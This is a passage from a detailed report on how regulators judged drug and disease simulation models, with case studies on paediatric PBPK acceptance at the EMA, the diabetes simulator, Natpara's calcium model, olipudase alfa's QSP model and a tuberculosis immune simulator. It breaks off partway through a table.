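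With Alyftrek, the problem extended beyond infancy. For adults, the simulations matched the interaction trials, and the company used them to work out dosing schedules for patients on CYP3A inhibitors, such as one dose a week with a strong inhibitor. For children under 40 kilograms, mostly aged 6 to 11, the predicted values for two of the drug's components, vanzacaftor and deutivacaftor, were 1.32 and 1.5 times the measured ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's omission of CYP3A4 maturation. If these ratios refer to exposure, that omission should have caused the opposite error. Immature enzymes remove a drug more slowly, so a model that ignored immaturity would predict too little exposure in children. Whatever the cause, measurements in children revealed an error that had not appeared in adults.

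The FDA has accepted some PBPK models for children. Zhu's examples include solifenacin, a bladder drug, and risdiplam, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. Simulations informed the children's doses on solifenacin's label. For risdiplam, a company simulated the drug's effect on midazolam in patients from two months to 18 years old.

For Europe there is a count. Yu, Ursino and colleagues (2026), in *Usage and regulatory acceptance of PBPK models in paediatric drug applications*, collected 25 cases from the EMA's public assessment reports for 2015 to 2024. They rated each model's influence afterwards, using the terms of ICH M15, and compared the ratings with the outcomes:

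| Model influence | Accepted | Refused | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| High | 3 | 5 | 38% |

The trend is in the direction one would expect from M15, but the numbers are small. If influence made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide between low- and high-influence models about three times in ten. Yu and colleagues also rated influence from public summaries that reported the outcomes, and knowing that the EMA refused a model may make its intended influence look larger. Having two people read each report reduces careless errors more than it reduces hindsight bias.

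The breakdown by purpose is more informative. Some companies used a model for more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than 25.

| Purpose of the simulation | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the dose for a study in children | 6 | 2 |
| Set a dose for children from adult data, with some measurements in children | 4 | 4 |
| Set a dose for children from adult data, with no measurements in children | 2 | 4 |
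| Predict the effect of a different formulation | 3 | not reported |
| Skip an interaction study | not reported | 3 |

Companies did best when the simulation only chose the dose for a study, because the study would then show whether the dose was right. *European regulatory perspective on pediatric physiologically based pharmacokinetic models* recommends this approach and calls it "learn-and-confirm". The EMA turned down half of the dose extrapolations that came with measurements from children. The most common reason it gave for a refusal was a lack of data to evaluate the model. In the 18 cases that reported the number of children, the median was 48 and the smallest group had 13.

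Acceptance was also a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because a regulator can agree to a starting dose for a closely monitored study without believing the model is right. According to Yu and colleagues, European regulators considered most of these models premature and explicitly called the model adequate in only half of the cases.

### The EMA's record on adult applications

The EMA's caution extends beyond models for children. *Current Use of Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic modeling in New Medicinal Product Approvals* (Paul et al., 2025), a review by the agency's staff, covers all 95 new medicines approved in 2022 and 2023 on a full application. Of those files, 25 contained PBPK modelling, or 26%, almost the same share as at the FDA. The companies proposed 65 uses for the models, 69% of them to predict interactions involving enzymes or transporters. The EMA did not consider most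 of the models qualified for their intended use.

The two agencies were answering slightly different questions, so their records are not directly comparable, even though the EMA's looks much harsher. The EMA requires a model to be qualified for its intended use before it can be a key source of evidence, but a model that misses that standard can still support a conclusion that rests mainly on trials. The FDA's reviewers asked whether a simulation was adequate for one statement on one label, and a statement such as "avoid this combination" needs less precision than a new dose. Both reviews also cover only approved drugs, so they exclude models from failed or withdrawn applications.

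Even so, the European figures show that regulators do not automatically accept PBPK models for drug interactions, the use for which PBPK has its best record. The Simcyp opinion of July 2025 came too late for any of these applications, but it should spare later applicants some of the argument about enzyme inhibition.

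## The diabetes simulator and Natpara: early uses of whole-system disease models

A PBPK model describes how a drug moves through the body, but it includes little of the body's response beyond the changes some drugs cause in enzyme levels. A QSP model includes more of that response. For example, when a drug lowers blood sugar, the pancreas releases less insulin, which pushes the sugar back up, so a model without this feedback would overestimate the drug's effect. But feedback also makes the equations depend on one another, so a wrong number in one of them can distort the rest.

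Two early whole-system models that influenced the FDA describe diseases in which a feedback loop has failed. In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas has lost the cells that make insulin. In hypoparathyroidism, glands in the neck make too little of the hormone that controls calcium.

### A feedback loop in two equations

A minimal model of the insulin loop has one equation for glucose and one for insulin:

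rate of change of G = P − (a + s × I) × G

rate of change of I = b × G − k × I

G is the concentration of glucose in the blood, and I is the insulin level as a multiple of its normal value before breakfast. P is the rate at which glucose enters the blood from the liver and food. The body removes some glucose without insulin (a) and more when insulin is present, depending on how sensitive the person is to it (s). The pancreas releases insulin in proportion to glucose (b), and the body clears the insulin at rate k.

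Suppose P is 5 millimoles per litre per hour, a and s are both 0.5 per hour, and b is a fifth of k. Glucose then settles at 5 millimoles per litre, which is normal before breakfast, and insulin at 1. If a long, slow meal doubles P and insulin stays at 1, glucose settles at 10. If insulin responds to the extra glucose, it rises to about 1.6 and glucose settles at 7.8.

In type 1 diabetes b is zero. Without treatment, glucose in this model is 10 before breakfast and 20 during the meal. A pump that holds insulin at 1 brings fasting glucose back to 5 only if s is 0.5. In a patient twice as sensitive to insulin, the same setting lowers it to 3.3, which is low enough to cause confusion, and further falls can cause seizures or death. Insulin from a pump also takes a while to reach the blood, so a controller that reacts only to the current glucose reading can easily give too much.

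### Testing insulin algorithms on virtual patients

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. Developers used to test such algorithms in animals before trying them in people. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, 2009) describes the simulator's three parts. The largest is a population of virtual patients. The second imitates the measurement errors of three commercial sensors, and the third imitates how two commercial pumps deliver insulin in small steps. Simulating the devices made the test harder, because an algorithm that works with perfect readings may overdose a patient when the sensor reads too high.

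The equations for glucose and insulin came from data on 204 healthy people, according to Visentin, whose doctoral thesis at Padova extended the simulator. Researchers had measured glucose and insulin in the participants' blood and estimated how fast glucose entered and left it. The flow estimates made it possible to determine more of the parameters from the data. In the small model above, doubling P, a and s together leaves fasting glucose at 5, and distinguishing the two versions requires measuring the flow.

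The modellers then changed the parameter ranges to represent people with type 1 diabetes. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* explains that each virtual patient is one set of parameter values, drawn from a joint distribution. A joint distribution reflects which values tend to occur together, so few virtual patients have combinations of traits that are rare in reality. The modellers generated 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Modellers still disagree about how to build such populations and how to tell whether they resemble real ones.

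Kovatchev compared the simulations with the glucose swings of people with type 1 diabetes after test meals and judged the match adequate. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a recent review, nevertheless describes the simulator as "validated only in silico", which is too harsh given that comparison. But the evidence was narrow, since it covered responses to meals and the simulator was originally based on healthy people.

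According to the review *Diabetes Technology*, the simulator runs a day of treatment for one virtual patient in under two seconds, so a developer could try an algorithm on all 300 in less than ten minutes. *In silico preclinical trials: methodology and engineering guide* (Patek, Bequette and colleagues, 2009) proposed a standard set of tests, partly so that developers could use the results when they asked the FDA for permission to start human studies.

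Passing those tests was weaker evidence of safety than the number of virtual patients might suggest. If an algorithm causes no dangerous lows in 100 randomly chosen adults, a common statistical rule puts the true rate below about 3%. That rule doesn't apply to the virtual adults, because their designers chose them to span a wide range of patients, not at random. The virtual adults also all followed the same equations, so a hazard that the equations left out could not appear in any of them. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, a given meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, whereas real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day and many have a rise in glucose around dawn. An algorithm that handled mornings badly could have passed until the 2017 version added these changes.

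Failure in the simulator is more informative than success. An algorithm that causes dangerously low blood sugar in virtual children is probably a bad one, and a developer can discard it without hurting anyone. *Diabetes Technology* likewise warns that good simulated results do not guarantee good results in people, and recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs.

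The FDA could accept such a limited tool because it replaced weak animal tests and human trials still followed. Tests on a few diabetic dogs or pigs reveal little about how an algorithm will treat a seven-year-old, so the simulator did not have to be very good to be an improvement. The early human trials took place under close supervision, where staff could give sugar if glucose fell. ICH had not yet written M15, but by its definitions the consequence of a wrong decision was fairly low, even though the simulator was the main evidence for going ahead. The trials could also expose the simulator's mistakes, which made later versions better.

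The FDA later widened the simulator's use to some tests of new insulins and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. The simulator replaces preclinical work in these uses too.

### Natpara and calcium in the urine

The second model concerns parathyroid hormone. Four small glands in the neck release it when calcium in the blood falls. In a briefing document for its outside advisers, the FDA (2014) explained that the hormone frees calcium from bone, makes the kidneys retain calcium, and helps the body make active vitamin D, which increases how much calcium it absorbs from food. The rise in blood calcium then suppresses further release of the hormone. Most patients with hypoparathyroidism in the trials discussed below had lost the hormone through surgery.

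The usual treatment is calcium tablets with active vitamin D. This restores calcium in the blood, but without the hormone too much of it passes into the urine, where it can form stones and damage the kidneys over time. NPS Pharmaceuticals made Natpara, an injection of the full hormone, to replace the missing supply.

In Natpara's main trial, which lasted 24 weeks, 53% of patients on the drug halved their calcium and vitamin D doses while keeping their blood calcium normal, compared with 2% on placebo. But Natpara did not lower urinary calcium more than placebo did. Daily excretion fell by 74 milligrams on Natpara and 84 milligrams on placebo during the trial, according to *A Phase I Randomized Trial* (Ing, Finkelman and colleagues, 2023).

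The FDA's reviewers suspected that the hormone disappeared too quickly. One of them, Manoj Khurana, told the advisory committee that calcium in the urine fell after each injection but returned to its starting level within 10 to 12 hours (Healio, *Advisory Committee recommends approval of PTH therapy for hypoparathyroidism*, 2014). NPS said the benefit lasted 12 to 16 hours.

A rough calculation supports this suspicion. The FDA's briefing document gives a peak of 300 picograms per millilitre after an injection and a normal range of 15 to 50. With a half-life of three hours, the level drops from 300 to 15 in about 13 hours, so for the other 11 hours of the day the patient has less hormone than a healthy person. Doubling the dose would add only one half-life, or three hours. Splitting the original dose into two injections that each peak at 150 would keep the level above 15 for about 20 hours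 a day, 10 after each injection.

This arithmetic does not predict how the extra hours of hormone would affect the rest of the system. They could push blood calcium too high or weaken bone. According to the FDA's document, a daily injection builds bone, while continuous exposure, or injections less than a day apart, breaks it down.

To study more of the system at once, the reviewers used a model that Peterson and Riggs had published in 2010. In the model, blood calcium depends on exchanges with the gut, kidneys and bone (see the diagram in Riggs, 2013). One type of cell builds bone and another breaks it down, and each regulates the other through chemical signals. Modellers adapted the model to hypoparathyroidism by adding glands that secrete too little hormone, the hormone's rise and fall after an injection, and the patient's calcium and vitamin D tablets.

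Some of the model's numbers came from data on a different drug, denosumab, an osteoporosis treatment that blocks one of the signals that activate bone-destroying cells. Riggs explains in later slides that trials which stopped and restarted denosumab helped modellers estimate how fast these signals act. As with the system parameters in a PBPK model, data on one drug tested a description of the body that modellers could use for another.

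In the FDA's simulations, 50 micrograms twice a day reduced calcium in the urine more than 100 micrograms once a day, and both regimens kept blood calcium in the normal range. Khurana, Zadezensky and colleagues concluded in *Use of a Systems Pharmacology Model Based Approach Toward Dose Optimization* (2019) that more frequent injections "may provide better control", and acknowledged that other kinds of model might have served as well. The arithmetic above suggests that the FDA could at least have raised the question of dosing frequency with a simpler model.

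The advisers voted 8 to 5 for approval. Kevin McBryde, a kidney specialist at the US National Institutes of Health who voted no, feared that patients would trade a poor quality of life for kidney failure. On 23 January 2015 the FDA approved Natpara for one injection a day, the schedule that NPS had tested. It also required NPS to run a trial of other doses or schedules after approval, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Approves NPS’ Natpara With Population And Distribution Restrictions*.

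*An industry perspective on current QSP trends in drug development* calls this the first reported instance of QSP influencing a regulatory decision. That is true only if you exclude the diabetes simulator, which the FDA had accepted seven years earlier for testing devices. The influence was also modest, since the FDA did not put twice-daily dosing on the label and based its approval on the placebo-controlled trial. If the simulation was wrong, the result would be a small trial that found nothing.

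### The trial that followed

Ing and colleagues ran the required trial between 2016 and 2019 for the drug's new owners. Thirty-three patients completed it. Each took 100 micrograms once on one day and, on another day at least five days earlier or later, either 25 or 50 micrograms twice. About half of them also took calcium tablets. The table gives average calcium in the urine over 24 hours, in millimoles, on the day before treatment and on Natpara, with the change worked out from the averages:

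| Natpara dose | Without calcium tablets | With calcium tablets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 micrograms twice | 9.4 to 4.9 (−48%) | 10.8 to 7.4 (−31%) |
| 50 micrograms twice | 10.2 to 5.1 (−50%) | 10.7 to 8.8 (−18%) |
| 100 micrograms once | 8.9 to 6.0 (−32%) | 9.7 to 7.9 (−18%) |

Without calcium tablets, the results tended in the direction the FDA's simulation had predicted, but with the tablets, two 50-microgram doses did no better than a single 100-microgram dose. Ing and colleagues found no significant difference between the two regimens and concluded that there was no clinically important difference.

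The trial was too weak to support that conclusion. The team did not base the trial's size on a calculation of how many patients it needed. By their estimate, it had an 18% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one seen without calcium tablets, and a less than 3% chance of detecting the difference seen with them. The analysis also treated the data as if separate groups had taken the two regimens, although the same patients took both. Comparing each patient's two days would probably have been more sensitive because it removes the differences between people.

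There were problems with the injections too. Among patients on calcium tablets, total exposure to the hormone was only about half as high with 50 micrograms twice a day as with 100 micrograms once a day, although the daily dose was the same. Ing and colleagues suspected that two patients had received only part of their doses, which alone could have hidden a benefit of the second injection.

One day of treatment also could not show whether two injections a day would thin patients' bones over the years. A longer trial might have answered both questions, but the FDA had asked only how dose and schedule affect hormone levels and calcium, which a short trial can measure.

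The manufacturer also had its own version of the model. Peyret, Rich and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Model to Support Dosing of rhPTH(1-84)*, refined it with data from 135 patients in five studies. They changed how the hormone enters the blood after an injection and assumed that the patients' kidneys respond less to it. The table gives the predicted share of patients who would still have too much calcium in the urine:

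| Total dose per day | One injection, men | One injection, women | Two half doses, men | Two half doses, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 micrograms | 62% | 74% | 51% | 64% |
| 50 micrograms | 45% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| 100 micrograms | 31% | 41% | 12% | 19% |

According to this model, 25 micrograms twice a day works about as well as 100 micrograms once a day, with half the hormone. The trial results are compatible with that, but they are probably not an independent check. The five studies included patients on 25 or 50 micrograms twice a day, and some of those patients may well have come from this trial.

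The prediction about calcium in the urine is easier to check. The model predicted that 100% of patients would have too much under the usual treatment. *Safety and Efficacy of 5 Years of Treatment With Recombinant Human Parathyroid Hormone* (Mannstadt, Clarke and colleagues, 2019), a study of once-daily Natpara, reported 69% at the start. The virtual patients may have had more severe disease than the real ones, or the model may have exaggerated the problem the drug was supposed to solve. After five years the share was 45%, within the range the model predicted for one injection a day. But the study had no control group, and in the earlier trial calcium in the urine had fallen on placebo too.

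Manufacturing problems then made it unlikely that anyone would run the larger and longer trial that could have shown whether two injections are better than one. Natpara's maker recalled it in the United States in September 2019 because of rubber particles. Takeda (2022), which owned the drug by then, announced that the FDA had refused to approve its proposed fix. The British medicines site emc lists the European brand, Natpar, as discontinued.

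Riggs's slides describe the FDA's suggestion for keeping hormone levels steadier as dosing twice a day or using a sustained-release product. In August 2024 the agency approved palopegteriparatide (Yorvipath), which slowly releases an active fragment of the hormone. *Reflections on prevention and treatment of post-thyroidectomy hypoparathyroidism* gives its half-life as 60 hours, against three for Natpara. At those rates, about three-quarters of a Yorvipath dose remains after a day, compared with less than half a percent of a Natpara dose. The approval fits the reviewers' reasoning but doesn't test the 2010 model, because the company had to show in its own trials that the drug worked.

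### What companies use QSP models for

The diabetes simulator replaced animal tests that were weak evidence anyway, and the calcium model gave the FDA a reason to ask for more evidence. Neither had to show that a treatment works. Like the interaction models, both predicted things that a short trial can measure. The simulator predicted blood glucose, and the calcium model predicted calcium in the blood and urine. Neither had to predict outcomes that take years to develop, such as kidney failure.

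Most QSP submissions to the FDA have also played a supporting role. FDA staff searched the agency's files and found none before 2013 and 157 from 2013 through 2020. The GSK speaker's figure for 2023 alone was more than 80. The total of 157 overstates the number of separate models, because the staff counted the same model again for each new application to test a drug. Some submissions contained a full model with code, and others only a short description of a plan.

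About two-thirds of the 157 dealt with how well a drug works, and nearly all of those were for choosing a dose. Most of them concerned the early and middle stages of testing, where a later trial would show whether the dose was right. Only about one in eight supported the dosing in an application to market a drug or to change an approved one. The rest of the 157 dealt with safety, above all the risk of liver damage.

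In seven of the 157, the model had a central role. Three were requests for the FDA to waive a clinical study, and in the other four the model predicted safety problems, such as loss of bone density, in place of a study. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of regulatory quantitative systems pharmacology submissions*, extended the search to the end of 2023 and found a similar division between effectiveness and safety. Such models have also been used for treatments in children, including olipudase alfa, an enzyme treatment for a rare inherited disease.

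In June 2026 the FDA proposed a use for QSP models that resembles the one it accepted for the diabetes simulator. Its draft guidance, meant partly to reduce reliance on animal studies, covers models that help set the first dose of a new drug given to human volunteers, which is the lowest dose that should have any biological effect. As with the insulin algorithms, a human trial follows at once and can show that the model is wrong. These volunteers may face more danger than those in the insulin trials, however, because staff can correct low blood sugar in minutes, while a new drug with a complicated mechanism may have no antidote.

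Drug companies welcomed the draft but disputed how much checking it calls for. According to *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the industry group PhRMA argued that nobody can compare predictions with independent data when no drug of the same kind has been given to people. It asked the FDA to accept other support, including a plausible mechanism and checks against the first human results as they arrive.

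PhRMA is right that the data may not exist, and checking the early results is sensible. A plausible mechanism is much weaker support. Deuruxolitinib's first PBPK model had a plausible mechanism but attributed most of the drug's breakdown to the wrong enzyme. The early results may also be weak evidence. AbbVie, which also commented, pointed out that the first groups of volunteers are small, sometimes a single person, and that their biological signals vary too much to judge a model by.

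## Olipudase alfa: a disease model in an approval for children

The FDA's *Integrated Review* of olipudase alfa (Xenpozyme) describes step by step how staff checked a quantitative systems pharmacology (QSP) model. Sanofi's subsidiary Genzyme had run a placebo-controlled trial only in adults and used the model to help argue that the result also holds for children. Sanofi announced the approval for both groups on 31 August 2022, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Approves Novel ASMD Treatment from Sanofi* (2022).

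### Too few children for a placebo trial

People with acid sphingomyelinase deficiency (ASMD) inherit two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down a fat called sphingomyelin. The fat builds up inside cells, mainly in the spleen, liver and lungs. In type A, the most severe form, it also damages the brain, and children rarely live past the age of three. People with type B have no brain disease, and most reach adulthood. Type A/B is intermediate in severity.

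Olipudase alfa is a manufactured copy of the enzyme, and patients receive it by infusion every two weeks. It cannot pass from the blood into the brain, so it treats only the rest of the body. Doctors raise the dose slowly over about four months, because breaking down a large store of sphingomyelin at once releases a large amount of its by-product, ceramide. Single high doses killed mice with the disease within three days.

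The disease affects 0.4 to 0.6 in 100,000 births, or roughly 14 to 22 babies a year in a country the size of the United States. BioSpace's *Sanofi Wins FDA Approval for First ASMD Drug* reports about 120 American patients. Genzyme needed centres in six countries to enrol 20 children. No other approved treatment existed, so a placebo group would have left some very sick children untreated for a year. All 20 therefore received the drug.

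In the adult trial, the FDA compared 13 people on olipudase alfa with 18 on placebo. After a year, spleen volume had fallen by 39% on the drug and had not changed on placebo. The lungs' ability to pass gas into the blood, which doctors measure with a trace of carbon monoxide, had improved by 24% on the drug and 3% on placebo. A score of symptoms from the enlarged spleen did not improve more on the drug than on placebo.

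The FDA based its main analysis of the children on the eight who received the version of the drug Genzyme planned to sell. Their spleens shrank by 47% on average and their livers by 37%. Lung function improved by 51%, but only three of the eight had it tested. One child was under two, and none had type A.

The FDA may accept adult evidence for children if the disease and the response to treatment are similar enough in both groups. Genzyme based its case for similarity on the common genetic cause, the children's results and the QSP model, but did not use the model to choose the dose.

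### From enzyme to organ

The model has four layers. The first is a PBPK model of the drug. The second calculates how fast cells break down sphingomyelin. The third calculates how badly the stored fat impairs macrophages, the scavenger cells that collect most of it in the spleen and lungs. The fourth uses that impairment to calculate the two clinical measures, spleen volume and gas transfer in the lungs. A published version has 52 differential equations, according to *QSPcc reduces bottlenecks in computational model simulations*.

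A single simplified equation conveys the idea of the second layer:

rate of change of S = k − k × (r + d) × S

S is the amount of sphingomyelin in a cell as a multiple of the healthy level, and k sets the speed of turnover. The patient's own enzyme works at a fraction r of normal activity, and the drug adds a further fraction d. Without the drug, S settles at 1/r, so a patient with 20% of normal activity stores 5 times the healthy amount, and one with 1% stores 100 times. If the drug adds half of normal activity, these patients settle at 1.4 and 2.0 times the healthy amount. In this model, a severely ill child and a mildly ill adult have the same disease with a different r. The full model also caps how much sphingomyelin a cell can hold, so it predicts smaller differences between patients.

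Genzyme's modellers assumed that cells keep a second store of sphingomyelin outside the compartment where the enzyme works. They could not observe this store directly, but included it because it would explain the pattern of breakdown products in patients' blood.

In the organ layer, the spleen's volume is the sum of its normal size, a part that swells and shrinks quickly, and a part that shrinks slowly, possibly because of scarring. The lung measurements did not show separate fast and slow parts, so the lung model is simpler.

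| Layer | Main sources of its numbers |
|---|---|
| Drug in the body | Four preclinical studies; a 26-week trial in five adults |
| Sphingomyelin in cells | Laboratory measurements of the enzyme's speed; a single-dose trial in adults; the five-adult trial |
| Macrophage function | The five-adult trial |
| Spleen and lungs | A study of untreated patients; the five-adult trial; the placebo-controlled trial; the children's trial; a long-term follow-up of treated patients |

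The trial with five adults contributed to every layer, which is a lot to ask of five people.

### How the FDA reviewed the model

The reviewers first sorted the parameters by origin. Some had fixed values, the same for every patient, from the literature or laboratory studies. For others, the company had estimated an average from published, preclinical and clinical data. A third group varied from patient to patient, and the company calibrated these by adjusting them until the simulation matched each person's measurements. According to Zhu, FDA staff also checked the quality of the data and whether the biological and mathematical assumptions were plausible.

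The model has more than a hundred parameters, and the company used sensitivity analysis to find the influential ones. It raised 72 of them by 20%, one at a time, and recorded how much each result changed. It then varied the influential ones together, because a change in one parameter can strengthen or cancel the effect of another.

The company chose 12 parameters to calibrate, based on that analysis and what biologists knew about the disease. One describes how fast the drug disappears from the blood, five concern fats in the blood, four the spleen and two the lungs. The company fitted them separately to each of 22 adults and 16 children. Neves Zaph, Leiser and colleagues, in *QSP-model based assessment of mechanistic similarity of disease and response to olipudase*, call each fitted version a patient's "virtual twin". At least half of the 16 children had received the earlier version of the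 drug, which the FDA left out of its main analysis. Results with the two versions were similar, so this probably made little difference.

The company fitted the parameters in sequence, from the drug to the blood fats, the lungs and finally the spleen. The FDA's reviewers worried that a different order would give different answers, so they asked the company to try other orders. The comparison satisfied them, and they agreed that fixing the early layers first helps to pin down the later parameters. However, this method passes any error in an early layer on to the later ones.

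A close fit is not strong evidence when a model has this many adjustable parameters. The company's separate statistical analysis used 274 spleen measurements from 54 patients, or about five each. If the QSP model had a similar amount of data, the company was using four adjustable spleen parameters to match about five measurements per patient.

The reviewers also ran the company's files themselves. They compared the equations with the code, reproduced the reported results and had the company correct faults in its scripts. Such checks can catch simple mistakes. In its separate statistical analysis, for example, the company had at first used the wrong input files for the simulations it sent to the FDA.

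### Testing whether children and adults are alike

Neves Zaph and colleagues at Sanofi set out four criteria for similarity between children and adults. The same equations should describe both groups and fit them about equally well. The fitted parameters should have similar values, and changing them should have similar effects.

By these criteria the two groups were mostly alike, but the test of parameter values was lenient. The company counted a parameter as different only if two statistical tests both detected a difference. One of them, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the share of patients below each possible value. With 22 adults and 16 children, it detects a difference only if those shares are at least about 45 percentage points apart at some value, for instance if half of the adults but nearly all of the children fall below it. A test with a set margin, like the one Certara used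 to compare versions of Simcyp, would have required the company to show that the groups were similar.

Three parameters still differed between adults and children: the rate at which the drug disappears from the blood, the rate at which the body clears ceramide, and the patient's remaining enzyme activity. Changing either of the first two from the adult to the child average hardly altered the simulated results.

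Remaining enzyme activity was lower in children than in adults, and lowest in the youngest. This is probably because people with the least enzyme fall ill and are diagnosed earlier, and die younger, so few of them appear in a group of adults. But the company had inferred this activity from the fats in each patient's blood, so saying that children have less enzyme is partly another way of saying that they had more of these fats.

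An FDA reviewer then tested whether disease severity changes the response. The reviewer gave every virtual child a remaining enzyme activity of 1%, then 20%, and simulated a year of treatment each time. Spleens started larger with 1% activity but shrank by a similar proportion, 62% against 67%. Virtual adults showed a similar pattern. The simulation was useful because nobody can change a real child's enzyme activity and repeat the treatment. However, real children's spleens shrank by only 47%. Part of the gap may arise because the simulations began with the size that an untreated spleen would eventually reach, while a young child's spleen may still be growing towards it.

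### Trial data used twice

The FDA's account of the validation is not entirely consistent. The FDA writes that the company compared its simulations with clinical data it had not used to develop the model. But the FDA's table of data sources lists the five-adult trial, the placebo-controlled trial and the children's trial under development, refinement and validation alike. Both can be true if the company held back some patients or measurements, but the FDA does not explain how the company divided the data.

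Even with such a split, the tests were not fully independent. The company built its virtual adults from values fitted to adults in two of these trials, and its virtual children by resampling from the real children in the third. Virtual children made this way should resemble the children in that trial, so a match mainly shows that the fitting worked.

Suppose a child's spleen is 17 times the normal size and shrinks to 9 times after a year, a fall of 47%. In one version of the model, half of the excess shrinks quickly and the other half is permanent scar, so the spleen stays at 9 times normal. In another, all of the excess halves every year, so the spleen reaches 5 times normal after two years. Both versions match the scans at the start and at one year exactly. A scan at two years would tell them apart, but it would test the model's prediction only if the modellers had not already used it to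 choose between the versions.

The company also compared its simulations with data on blood fats in healthy people, sphingomyelin in the spleens of untreated type A patients, and the fall in liver sphingomyelin during treatment. These are better tests of the model's chemistry, but none of them covers how a child's spleen or lungs respond to the drug, which was the point in dispute.

A more convincing test would have been to fit the model to adults alone, estimate each child's remaining enzyme activity from a blood sample taken before treatment, and predict what a spleen scan would show a year later. Modellers are reluctant to leave any patients out when there are so few. Zhu lists external validation and repeated validation against new trials among the open problems in assessing mechanistic models, and describes the FDA's review process as still evolving.

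### What the model added

The reviewers concluded that the model provided "supportive evidence" that the disease and the drug's action are similar in children and adults. They wrote that it could support approval for children "in addition to the observations from clinical trials". They rated the model's influence and risk as low for types B and A/B, because the trial had already shown the benefit in children.

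The FDA would very probably have approved the drug for these children without the model. Their spleens had shrunk by nearly half, while those of adults on placebo had not shrunk at all. When the FDA's clinical reviewers explained why adult evidence applies to children, they cited the shared cause of the disease, the way the drug works and the children's results, and did not mention the QSP model.

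The known mechanism counted for a great deal. The FDA usually expects two controlled trials, but here it accepted one, together with the well-understood cause of the disease, the drug's action and blood tests. In the blood tests, a by-product of stored sphingomyelin fell by 78% in treated adults over a year and did not fall significantly on placebo. Olipudase alfa replaces the one enzyme that patients lack, and the tests showed it working, so the argument from mechanism did not depend on a mathematical model of the disease.

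The model connected the measurements, which gave a possible explanation of why sicker children could respond just as well as adults. Reviewers could also use it to vary disease severity while holding everything else constant.

A simpler statistical model was more informative about the dose than the QSP model. When an FDA reviewer used the QSP model to simulate an average adult, any dose from half the normal one upwards gave almost the same result after a year. The statistical model allowed for differences between patients, and it identified five who might benefit from weekly infusions, mostly because their bodies removed the drug quickly or responded weakly to it. The approved schedule is still one infusion every two weeks.

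The model could have mattered most for type A, because the company had no trial data on these patients. For this group, the FDA rated both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as medium. It still rated the overall risk as low, because the model's conclusion agreed with current science and nobody proposed to use a number from it. The low rating therefore depended partly on reviewers already believing the conclusion on other grounds. The FDA approved the drug for type A by reasoning that the same missing enzyme damages the same organs as in the patients studied in trials.

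The model did not cover the main danger for the youngest patients, severe allergic reactions, because it has no layer for the immune system. The one child under two in the trial had such a reaction, and a 16-month-old boy with type A, who received the drug through an expanded access programme, had two. The first child later resumed treatment, but the boy did not. The FDA put a boxed warning about these reactions on the label and required the company to follow type A patients and children under two for five years.

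## The tuberculosis simulator: why disease models are hard to qualify

The FDA accepted the olipudase alfa model as supporting evidence for a single drug, so Genzyme never had to show that the model would work for another. Qualification by the EMA, which Simcyp obtained, does require that. Between 2021 and 2024, an EU-funded research project called In Silico World sought the EMA's advice on qualifying a tuberculosis simulator. The agency gives this kind of advice on a plan before anyone applies for a formal opinion. The project received a letter of support in February 2024.

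In the presentation *Regulatory perspective on qualification of Modelling and Simulation based methods*, the Belgian regulator Musuamba Tshinanu explains how a letter of support differs from a positive opinion. For an opinion, the applicant gives the agency its raw data and code, and the agency's team reruns some of the analyses. The agency issues a letter of support at the applicant's request, to help the applicant obtain more data. A company cannot cite the letter as proof that a simulated dose is right.

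### Simulating an infection cell by cell

The Universal Immune System Simulator (UISS) is an agent-based model. It follows individual cells, whereas the disease models described so far use equations for totals, such as the amount of calcium in the blood. In *Experience with software platforms qualification for mechanistic models for agent-based modelling approaches*, its developer Pappalardo lists the parts of the model as agents, rules and an environment. In the tuberculosis version, the agents include bacteria and several kinds of immune cell, and the environment is a flat grid that represents part of a lung. At each time step, the program moves the agents, checks what is near each one and applies the rules. For example, a macrophage next to a bacterium may swallow it.

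A small change in a rule can determine whether an infection grows or shrinks. Suppose that at each step a bacterium has a 40% chance of being next to a macrophage that kills it, and that survivors divide in two. The population then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per step, so 10 bacteria become about 62 after ten steps. If the chance is 60%, the factor is 0.8 and about one bacterium remains. In UISS the chance also depends on where the cells are and how crowded they are, which is why it simulates them individually. The results also vary randomly between runs, so the developers have to run the same virtual patient many times to separate a drug's effect from chance.

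Each virtual patient has 22 inputs, such as age, vitamin D level and the virulence of the bacteria. Simulating a vaccine also requires its dose, its formulation and the way it acts on immune cells, which the developers take from preclinical studies.

### What the developers asked for

The developers wanted to help companies choose doses of therapeutic vaccines for tuberculosis. Doctors would usually give these vaccines alongside antibiotics to people who already carry the bacterium. Antibiotic treatment takes six months for ordinary tuberculosis and up to 24 months for resistant strains, and a vaccine might shorten it.

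The simulator would predict how each dose changes the level of interferon gamma, a protein that immune cells release to activate macrophages. A company would use the predictions to choose doses for an early trial, and later trials would determine the final dose. To test the simulator, the developers proposed to compare its predictions with the results of a finished trial of RUTI, a vaccine made from fragments of the tuberculosis bacterium. Participants in that trial had taken the antibiotic isoniazid for a month and then received two injections of either placebo or RUTI at 5, 25 or 50 micrograms.

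The project's company, Mimesis, submitted the plan in September 2022. According to In Silico World, the EMA's team advised it informally that November to narrow the context of use, because the plan did not specify the stage of disease, the type of vaccine, the patients' age and HIV status, or drug resistance. The formal procedure ran from April to December 2023. Pappalardo summarises the agency's answers to the three main questions:

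| Question | EMA's answer | Main reservations |
|---|---|---|
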